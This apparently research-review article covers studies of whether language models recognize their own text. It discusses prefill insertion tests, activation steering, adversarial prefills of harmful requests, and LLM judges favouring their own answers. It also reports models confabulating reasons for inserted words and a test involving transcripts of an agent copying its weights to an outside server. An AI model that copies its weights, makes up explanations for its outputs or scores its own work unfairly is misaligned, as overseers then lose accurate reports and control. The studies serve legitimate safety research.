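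If a model has already settled on a topic, forcing it onto another one might make it less certain. To test this, G. and Lindsey paired each open-ended prompt with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took the first few words of Llama's own answer to the specific prompt, in this case "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill after each of the two prompts. They measured entropy over the rest of the answer, from the sixth token to the 300th.

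In all eight domains, the post-trained model had higher entropy when the prefill followed the open-ended prompt. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the figure, its caption and the abstract all match this result. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the prefill settled a topic that was otherwise open.

The prefilled words were the same after both prompts, and the model had written them itself, so a difference in style cannot explain the result. The difference was in how well the words fit each prompt. The model may have become less certain because haggis conflicted with the food it had planned to discuss. The surprise mechanism alone could also explain the drop in certainty, since "Haggis is" is an unlikely answer to a request to think of a food. In either case, a model's own words can have the same effect as someone else's when they don't fit the conversation.

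### Is it recognition or familiarity?

The entropy gap counts as implicit recognition if the term means only a measurable change in a model's predictions on its own text. It is less clear whether the model distinguishes text it wrote from text that is merely familiar.

A model's certainty depends on many things besides authorship. Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partly completed plan, followed by a message about what had happened next. The models spread probability over more next tokens after a message that disrupted the plan, or one made of random noise, than after one reporting that everything had gone as expected. G.'s test with famous texts showed that low entropy is not a reliable sign of authorship either.

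Yang and colleagues also offer an explanation of low entropy that does not involve recognition. They had a Llama base model write answers, with a smaller post-trained Llama supplying the next word whenever the base model's most likely word had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and the base model then became much more certain. Yang and colleagues suggest that base models already contain narrow, predictable ways of continuing a text and that post-training mainly steers models into them. If so, a model could be more certain on its own answers than on another model's because its own are closer to how it usually continues a text.

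The five-model comparison cannot rule out familiarity as the cause of the gap, because all the models came from different developers. If familiarity is the cause, the gap should shrink when the other text comes from a sibling model or a close imitator. For example, a Claude model should be nearly as certain when reading text by Kimi K3, whose style is very close to Claude's, as when reading its own. If the gap stayed the same size, that would be much stronger evidence that models recognize their own text.

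The best evidence for something beyond familiarity comes from the model's activations. G. and Lindsey compared how Llama represented surprise and entropy in conversations containing its own assistant turns and in those containing turns from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Although the model and chat format were the same, the directions that encoded these quantities were nearly unrelated in the two cases. By contrast, on web text, the post-trained Llama represented most of these quantities along directions similar to those in the base model. Reading its own text therefore seems to change both how certain Llama is and how it represents surprise and entropy. But the only other author in this test was a far smaller model, so Llama may have been responding to the quality of that model's writing.

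G. and Lindsey think both the likelihood of a text and its familiarity from training contribute to low entropy. They do not know how the model recognizes its own output. It may use writing style, the traits of its usual persona, a comparison with what it had intended to write, or a combination of these. They also leave open how surprise comes to influence entropy and why off-policy training is enough to produce the effect.

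The main follow-up so far is G.'s later paper on explicit recognition. G. reports spending considerable time looking for the mechanism without identifying it. The first 20 to 30 of Llama's 80 layers appear to matter most, which suggests to G. that the judgment relies more on direct features of the input than on later processing of its meaning. No other research group appears to have repeated the five-model comparison.

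G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models were well behind the frontier and that their prompts were simple. Training with more on-policy reinforcement learning might produce a different kind of recognition. They also did not test models working as agents, whose context mixes their own text with files, search results and the output of other programs, so it is unknown whether the effect persists in that setting.

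## Can a model tell that words in its own turn were put there by someone else?

A model could in principle compare a prefill with what it was about to generate, which it can't do with a passage a user pastes in from elsewhere. While reading a question, the model computes which answers are likely, and it can use the results later.

How much a model can learn from the comparison depends on the words. Suppose a model picks indie games over blockbuster games 95 percent of the time, and a tester inserts an answer in half of all conversations. If the inserted answer is always "blockbuster games", a model that finds it in its turn should be about 95 percent sure that someone put it there. If the inserted answer is always "indie games", the model should be only 51 percent sure.

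### Inserted preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial preferences, such as tea or coffee, because a model that backs away from an inserted statement about seizing power may just be refusing to say something harmful. They asked each model 1,527 questions in seven wordings each and kept a question only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences. Eight models had enough to be included.

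The researchers inserted text in three places:

- the start of the model's reasoning, breaking off in mid-sentence
- roughly the first 25 words of its answer
- a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice

The text argued either for the model's usual choice or for the other option. In the main tests, the model had written this text itself in a separate conversation, where it was told to argue for the assigned option.

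Wang and colleagues measured detection and reversion. To test detection, they asked the model after it had finished replying whether any of its earlier content had been inserted. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. The model reverted if its reply settled on something other than the inserted preference. The table shows Opus 4.5's results, as shares of all trials, when the inserted text argued against its usual choice.

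| Place of insertion | Flagged the insertion | Flagged it but kept the inserted preference | Reverted without flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never flagged an untouched answer, so its flags were reliable, but it missed most insertions. Its balanced accuracy was 55 to 68 percent. With no false alarms, that figure is halfway between the detection rate and 100 percent.

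Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89 percent of the inserted reasoning and 66 percent of the inserted answer openings, and wrongly flagged at most 4 percent of untouched answers. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Opus did worse in every setting when the question asked whether it had written every word but didn't mention tampering. In this comparison, its balanced accuracy on opposing text inserted into its reasoning rose from 72 percent to 96 percent when it could reason before answering, and to 86 percent when the prompt explained how prefills work and listed signs to look for. For inserted earlier answers, both changes lifted Opus from near chance to around 70 percent. Opus can therefore detect more than its immediate answers show, although the list of signs gives it help it would not normally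 have.

### Style affects detection, preference affects reverting

To separate the effects of style and content, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted texts without changing the argument. Rewording multiplied the odds of a flag by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A factor of 4.7 would raise a 10 percent detection rate to about 34 percent. Rewording had little consistent effect on whether models reverted.

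The direction of the inserted argument mattered mainly for reverting. When the text opposed a model's usual choice, the odds of reverting were 6.5 to 32 times as high across all eight models. The odds of a flag less than doubled for the Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, because opposing text made it more likely to flag an insertion but a foreign style did not.

A model can return to its usual answer without recognizing that someone else wrote the inserted one, because it still has its usual preference when it continues. After an inserted answer favoring a manicured lawn, Opus switched to a wildflower garden and explained that its first answer had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". It treated the inserted words as its own and made up a reason for changing its mind.

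The gap between reverting and detecting widened when the stakes were higher. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with moral questions and statements about topics like seeking power. With opposing text in its reasoning, Opus reverted 87 percent of the time, up from 49 percent on the trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the text fell from 67 to 53 percent. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or said it had been overthinking.

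Wang and colleagues also examined Opus's explanations for flagging insertions. For inserted answer openings, 77 percent of the explanations mentioned an unfamiliar voice, and 57 percent mentioned claims about tastes or experiences that Opus doesn't have, such as enjoying a snack. For inserted reasoning, nearly all mentioned odd structure, chiefly a visible tag marking the text as reasoning. The tag probably doesn't fully explain the flags, because an untouched answer printed in the paper has the same tag and Opus flagged few untouched answers.

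When an earlier answer had been inserted, half of Opus's explanations cited a contradiction between that answer and the final one. Opus had often created the contradiction itself by reverting. It could then infer the insertion by rereading the conversation, without recalling what it had originally meant to say.

Some models seem to ignore even extreme differences in style. When the inserted text was in pirate dialect, Opus flagged 93 percent of it and Sonnet nearly all of it, but DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076 examples. Gemma 3 27B flagged a third of the pirate text, 1 percent of all-caps text full of exclamation marks, and 96 percent of text in cute internet baby talk.

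### Misleading cues in longer transcripts

In a more realistic test, six models produced transcripts of ordinary chats, simulated office tasks and repairs of real software bugs from the SWE-bench collection. Each model then judged whether the assistant turns in a transcript were its own. When the judge was a Claude model, Wang and colleagues left out transcripts from other Claude models to avoid penalizing it for mistaking a closely related model's text for its own.

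No model did well in every setting. With a plainly worded question, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80 percent on software repairs and 52 percent on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41 percent on repairs and 74 percent on chats. Asking the models to reason first raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on repairs from 54 to 78 percent but lowered Opus 4.5's to 52 percent.

Some of the apparent recognition came from cues unrelated to authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini claimed one successful repair that Sonnet 4.5 had written, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." This resembles the quality heuristic, with success as the cue instead of good writing.

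Hidden tags were another cue. The testing software had accidentally attached them to some of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 noticed the tags and in some cases gave them as its reason for disowning a message. On chats, its attribution rate (apparently the share of transcripts it disowned) was 34 percent with the tags and 10 percent without. On software repairs, the rate was slightly lower with the tags.

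Opus 4.5 also denied writing 88 percent of transcripts in which an AI agent had begun serious misconduct, such as copying its own weights to an outside server. Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of Opus doing such things, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own. Opus may have denied writing the transcripts because they contained misconduct, rather than because it recognized that they had been inserted. Such tests are harder to interpret if a model behaves differently once it suspects that earlier turns are not its own.

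### Finding the odd turn out

The transcripts above differed in content as well as authorship, so Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from public datasets. In some versions, they replaced one assistant turn with text from another source, usually one of six other models. The model being tested rated, from 0 to 100, how likely this turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

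Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, so it would rate a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one 80 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.34, so they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious. Which of the six models had written the replacement made little difference to any model's score.

These scores don't measure whether a model recognizes its own text, because the original turns came from the datasets. A model could succeed by noticing that one turn didn't match the rest. In one conversation, the assistant's other messages were short and casual, and the replacement was a formal list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 85 because of the shift in style, while GPT-4o-mini rated it 10.

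When the user told them to continue without asking about tampering, each of the 14 models mentioned it in fewer than 1 percent of its replies. One conversation about a Holocaust denier contained an inserted passage about the programming tool LangChain. Sonnet 4 rated it 100 when asked about tampering, but when asked only to continue, the model ignored the passage and returned to the original subject.

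### Planting an intention

None of these results show whether a model relies on what it had been about to say when it judges inserted words. Lindsey tested this directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's activations before the inserted word.

Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered that it was an accident. A model could work this out either by rereading the sentence and recomputing what it would have said, or by retrieving the prediction it had made before the inserted word appeared.

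To find out which, Lindsey built a vector for each word. For "bread", this was the model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" minus its average activations on the same request with other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations while it read the sentence before the inserted reply. Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason the word had come to mind.

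Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, planting the matching concept significantly reduced how often Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. Planting a random concept served as a control, to check that the effect depended on the match and not just on the interference. Planting the matching concept after the inserted word, while the model processed the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects of the Claude models tested, though many others showed some effect.

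The model's verdict therefore depends on activations from before the inserted word, but whether those activations amount to a remembered intention is less clear. Lindsey planted the concept in the activations for the words of the sentence, so a model that computed its answer afresh from those activations would make the same mistake. Lindsey checked how well the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the planted concept had not overwritten the text. But Lindsey describes recomputing and recalling as two ends of a spectrum, and the experiment does not show exactly where on it the model's method falls.

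The effect was strongest when Lindsey intervened slightly past the middle of the network. In another experiment, where Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a planted concept, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through. Intervening at that layer had no effect in the experiment with inserted words, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeats the planted-concept experiment on open models and finds some evidence of introspection, though the results depend heavily on the prompt.

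### Changing the stored question

G. and Lindsey used a different intervention on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. As a model processes text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer in the KV cache. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to retrieve information from them. Replacing the cached entries for the user's question changes what the model can retrieve about it without changing any text.

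G. and Lindsey reused the pairs of open-ended and specific prompts from their work on entropy. Llama first answered the open-ended prompt. They then replaced the cached entries for that prompt with those for the specific one, and Llama reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. The table shows these steps for the food prompts.

| Llama's answer to "Think of a food" | Normal verdict | Verdict with the cache from "Describe haggis" |
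|---|---|---|
| A food it chose freely | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Inserted opening about haggis | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The replacement produced a false report of a prefill in all eight domains, although the best moment for the replacement varied. For the reverse test, G. and Lindsey used the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. In these domains, Llama normally gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, the probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

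G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama stores its intended topic while reading the user's prompt and later compares its answer with that topic. But the specific prompt names haggis, so the replacement also changes what Llama appears to have been asked. An answer about sushi would not fit a request to describe haggis, whatever Llama had intended. The normal verdicts are better evidence of an intention, because Llama reported haggis as inserted even though it fits the request "Think of a food." Llama must have used more than whether the answer fit the request, perhaps a stored choice of food or a new estimate of what it would have chosen.

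The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after Llama had finished its answer, just before Llama assessed whether there had been a prefill. Llama therefore seems to make the comparison when it assesses this, not continuously as it writes. The entropy effect, by contrast, appears while a model reads or writes a text, without the model being asked who wrote it.

G. and Lindsey tested whether the verdict still relied on the surprise signal behind part of that effect. They split the change caused by the replacement into the part that lay along the directions they had found for surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect on the verdict. In this experiment, explicit detection therefore used a different pathway from the implicit reaction. This fits Ackerman and Panickssery's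 earlier finding that a text's perplexity barely predicted whether a smaller Llama claimed the text as its own.

The separation may not hold for every kind of explicit recognition. When G. later asked the same 70-billion-parameter model whether it had written a summary, steering the model along a direction related to uncertainty strongly changed its answer. The summary was not in the model's own turn, so the model had no earlier plan to compare it with and may have had to rely on other signals.

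### When models claim inserted answers

Open models are much less reliable when the inserted text is harmful. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They began each model's answer to a harmful request with text that appeared to comply, let the model continue, and then asked Lindsey's question about whether it had meant to say that. Their main results cover requests where the inserted opening changed whether a safety classifier judged the answer safe.

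On average, the models said they had intended just over a quarter of the prefilled answers. They also claimed only about half of their untouched answers, so a denial was weak evidence of an insertion. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the two rates. It was largest for Qwen3-14B, at 74 percentage points, though that model still claimed 13 percent of the prefilled answers. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little or no gap, or claimed prefilled answers more often than untouched ones.

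Much of the gap seems to reflect disapproval of harmful content. When models disowned an answer, Llama models most often cited their policies, and Gemma models most often cited a failure of their safety systems. Nguyen and colleagues then removed a direction linked to refusing harmful requests from the activations of six models, and the gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all of them. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in four of the six, so some of the change may have come from disrupting the models in general. But in Gemma 3 27B, removing random directions left the gap near its original size, while removing the refusal direction almost closed it.

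Inserting harmless text unrelated to the request helped show whether the models had been reacting to harmful content or to the insertion itself. With this text, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed almost no gap, which suggests that they had been reacting to the harm. Two Gemma models showed a gap at least as large as with harmful text, possibly because the inserted words didn't fit the conversation.

The answers also changed when Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response. The three larger Qwen models almost always denied tampering, whether or not it had happened. Training could widen the gap on the question about intention in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Training also made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful prefill.

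Gemma 3 27B was tested in both this study and the one by Wang and colleagues. It almost never flagged an inserted preference. In part of Nguyen and colleagues' data, it was about 12 points more likely to deny tampering after a prefilled answer than after its own, even though it was less likely to say that it had meant the prefilled answer. A model like this can therefore disown words without concluding that someone else wrote them. Lindsey asked Claude about intention, so that experiment shows how Claude decides whether it meant a word. Claude may decide in a different way whether someone inserted the word.

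## Do models favor their own text more than its quality deserves?

Developers use models as judges because people cannot grade thousands of answers quickly or cheaply. A judge may pick the better of two answers, score each answer alone, rank a set of answers, or check an answer against a rubric (a list of yes/no criteria). Its verdicts can decide a model's leaderboard rank, and some developers also use them as training rewards. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical benchmarks that found models increasingly judging other models' outputs, and sometimes their own.

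LLM judges have biases unrelated to authorship. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarizes research showing that the order, length and tone of answers affect verdicts. A model that writes long answers and also rates them more highly will therefore tend to favor its own, even if it cannot recognize them.

### When winning is deserved

Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99 percent of its competitors'. Most of those wins were probably deserved rather than the result of extreme bias, because the eight judges together also ranked Opus clearly first. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30 percent of the others, which,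 taken alone, would suggest a bias against its own text.

To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave it. Opus ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, and Qwen 3.5 ranked its own 0.73 places higher. By this measure, the two judges were biased to a similar degree despite their opposite win rates.

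Measuring self-preference requires an independent standard of a text's quality, such as a checkable answer, human ratings or the judgments of outside models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as "gold judges". Outside models have their own biases, so their judgments are a weaker standard than a correct answer.

Early studies often had no such standard. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, note that research from 2023 and 2024 typically used open-ended tasks such as dialogue and summaries, and found that larger, more capable models favored themselves more. Fair judges would produce the same pattern, because more capable models tend to write better answers.

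### Subtracting a judge's ordinary errors

Even with a good standard, some apparent bias is just poor judging. In an invented example, a judge and a rival model answer the same questions. The judge alone is right on 300 of them, and the rival alone is right on 100. The judge then compares the answers without knowing which are correct.

| First answer | Second answer | Comparisons | Judge picks the first |
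|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own, correct | Rival's, wrong | 300 | 270 (90%) |
| Judge's own, wrong | Rival's, correct | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| A third model's, wrong | Rival's, correct | The same 100 questions | 40 (40%) |

The judge picks its own answer 315 times out of 400, or 79 percent of the time, although that answer deserved to win 75 percent of the time. The gap is small because the judge's errors partly cancel out. It picks its own answer 45 times when that answer should have lost, and rejects it 30 times when it should have won.

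The judge prefers its own wrong answer almost half the time, which gives it 45 unearned wins. These questions are hard for the judge, which got all of them wrong itself. Nearly 90 percent of the unearned wins reflect ordinary error, since the last row shows that the judge picks a wrong answer 40 times even when a third model wrote it. That leaves only 5 to attribute to self-preference.

### Math, facts and code

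Chen and colleagues measured the equivalent of the first two rows. Their 11 judges were Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of a fixed set of seven models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, on math problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, and programming tasks. Judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

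Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, and these preferences were mostly justified. When exactly one of two math answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97 percent of the time. On the other two tasks, the strongest judges were right 81 to 89 percent of the time in such cases.

When the same model's own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer to a correct one 86 percent of the time on math and 73 percent on MMLU. On both tasks, stronger models were more likely to make this mistake, though they gave fewer wrong answers overall. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. But a strong model's wrong answers are mainly to hard questions, where it might have trouble recognizing the correct answer no matter who wrote the wrong one.

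Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by adding the equivalent of the third row. For each question that a judge got wrong, they found other models' wrong answers to the same question. They measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own wrong answer over a better one, and the same probability for the other models' wrong answers. The difference is the excess that ordinary error does not explain.

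They applied this baseline to the tests from four earlier studies, 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half the results lost statistical significance. That percentage is an average, and the models differ widely, as the MMLU results show.

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers (points) |
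|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | −5.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 0.9 |

The excess rose with size in all three families, which partly supports the earlier finding that larger models favor themselves more. However, the two largest excesses, for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, come from only 58 and 50 questions. On math, only the two largest Qwen models showed a significant excess, of 12 and 20 points, and each got fewer than 25 questions wrong. On code, no model's excess was above about 10 points.

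Summaries gave the opposite result. Roytburg and colleagues reused the news collections on which Panickssery and colleagues had tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and they used GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. GPT-4 chose its own inferior CNN/DailyMail summaries 49 percent of the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries about 67 percent of the time. In both collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each chose their own inferior summaries about 20 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries. Both were among the first models that researchers described as favoring their own text.

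A judge could also favor its own text more than its quality deserves because it repeats its own mistakes. If it works through a multiple-choice question again, it may reach the same wrong answer and so prefer its own response to one from a model that made a different mistake. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise, so repeated mistakes are probably not the whole explanation.

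### Checking answers against a rubric

A rubric reduces the role of taste, since the judge only decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests the code must pass.

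They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and measured how often the judge wrongly passed them. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 30 percent of the criteria its own answers failed and 20 percent of those that other models' answers failed, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a judge that is equally lenient with all models also gets 1.

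The table gives the ratios for six of the judges. It includes HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that require doctors' own judgment. The researchers used a majority vote of five models as the standard for HealthBench.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
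| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. On HealthBench, six were significantly above 1 and four significantly below.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks because its denominator is very small. GPT-5 judged 97 percent of the code tests correctly, so it rarely passed unrelated models' failures. If it passed 0.5 percent of those failures, for instance, a ratio of 20 would mean that it passed 10 percent of its own.

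GPT-5's mistakes may also be unusually hard to spot. GPT-oss-120B, the other OpenAI model in the study, was more lenient toward GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 9.0) than toward its own (6.0). When Pombal and colleagues grouped solutions by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect, but a substantial bias remains.

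With each judge's general leniency subtracted, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 above the standard on HealthBench, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. Gemma 3 4B, a much weaker judge, gave itself 10.9 extra points. The other ten judges all scored themselves within 3 points of the standard, five of them below it.

Judges also showed much more self-preference on IFEval when choosing between two answers than when scoring answers or using a rubric. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter baseline, found inconsistent effects and often more bias in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that increasing reasoning effort on IFEval did not reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

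### Open-ended answers of equal quality

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares only answers that outside judges rated about equally. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Three human experts also grouped answers by quality, using deliberately difficult cases, and their groups matched the score-based ones about 80 percent of the time.

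Each model then judged its own answers against equally rated ones, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19 percent, compared with a baseline of 42 percent. Eight models favored their own answers by 9 to 31 percentage points, nine disfavored them by 4 to 23 points, and three had a difference near zero.

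More capable models were not reliably fairer. The quality of a model's own answers had no clear relationship with its bias. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80 percent of the time. Of those 13, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavored them by more than 8, and three fell in between.

Yang and colleagues' subtraction does not remove general preferences for a style, although they say it does. When both answers in a pair come from other models, each is treated in turn as the designated one, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers. Subtracting this baseline corrects for judges whose choices change when the order of the answers changes. But a model that prefers cheerful answers and writes cheerfully would still appear to favor itself, and one that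 prefers styles unlike its own would appear to disfavor itself.

The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues have the same limitation, though they cover the newest models. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, at 2.94 and 2.22 places, and ranged from 0.32 to 1.24 for the rest. Removing the scoring criteria barely changed the average. In simulated patient consultations, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

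Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. A judge that scores every answer harshly can do both, so the researchers relied mainly on ranks. The standard for quality is still only the judgments of seven other models, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol's criteria for a good medical answer are unusual, they will affect both what it writes and how it judges.

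A model's self-preference also varies between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated its own code but tended to choose other models' answers to everyday requests. OpenAI's recent models are more consistent. GPT-5 and both versions of GPT-5.6 favored themselves in code, medical conversations or medical questions, whereas the older GPT-4 did not favor its own summaries more than their quality deserved.

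### Preference for related models

A judge might favor text by other models from its own developer, which may share its training data and style. Testing this requires leaving out the judge's own text. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but one of the two was always the judge's own.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoided this problem because its judges never scored their own outputs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that judges from four families of open models gave related models a bonus of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Żatuchin also describes a study by Philipp and colleagues that used physicians' ratings of clinical answers as the standard and found bonuses of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 points within the Gemma family.

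Pombal and colleagues also left out the judge's own text. GPT-5 wrongly marked GPT-oss-120B's failed code tests as passed at about 12 times the rate it did for unrelated models, and the two Claude models over-credited each other by 60 to 70 percent. Pombal and colleagues report that, on HealthBench, Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models, especially Gemma 3 4B. But the two larger Gemma judges gave that model 3.1 and 4.4 extra points, while both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges gave it between 3.2 and 4.9. Its answers seem to have appealed to many judges, related or not.

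### Preference for AI text over human text

A judge may also favor AI text in general. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two products, two research papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a human and once by a model. The study also had people make some of the choices, to check whether the AI descriptions were simply better.

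Żatuchin reports that all five models in the study chose the product with GPT-4's description over the one with the human description 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people did so 36 percent of the time. The result for research papers was less clear. An early version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), found that people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts 60 percent of the time, so the models may have been responding partly to quality.

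In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models weren't shown who wrote each description, so the preference need not come from recognizing AI authorship. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts. This makes poor human writing a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models recognized AI text.

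The same data can show whether a model likes its own descriptions more than other models'. All five models served as both writers and judges, so Żatuchin could fit this equation:

y = μ + a + b + γ·s + e

Here y is how often a judge chose a writer's text over the human text, μ is the overall average, a is the writer's general appeal, b is the judge's general tendency to choose AI text, and e is noise. The variable s is 1 when the judge and writer are the same model and 0 otherwise. The extra preference for a model's own text, γ, equals the average of the five own-model results minus the average of the other 20.

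| Items | Judge's own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

Combining the three gives a premium of 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To check how often chance would produce a premium this large, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The test would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97 percent of the time, but it could easily have missed one below about 3 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not favor each other's text, but one pair is too few to settle whether models from the same family do. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public, so anyone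 can repeat the calculation.

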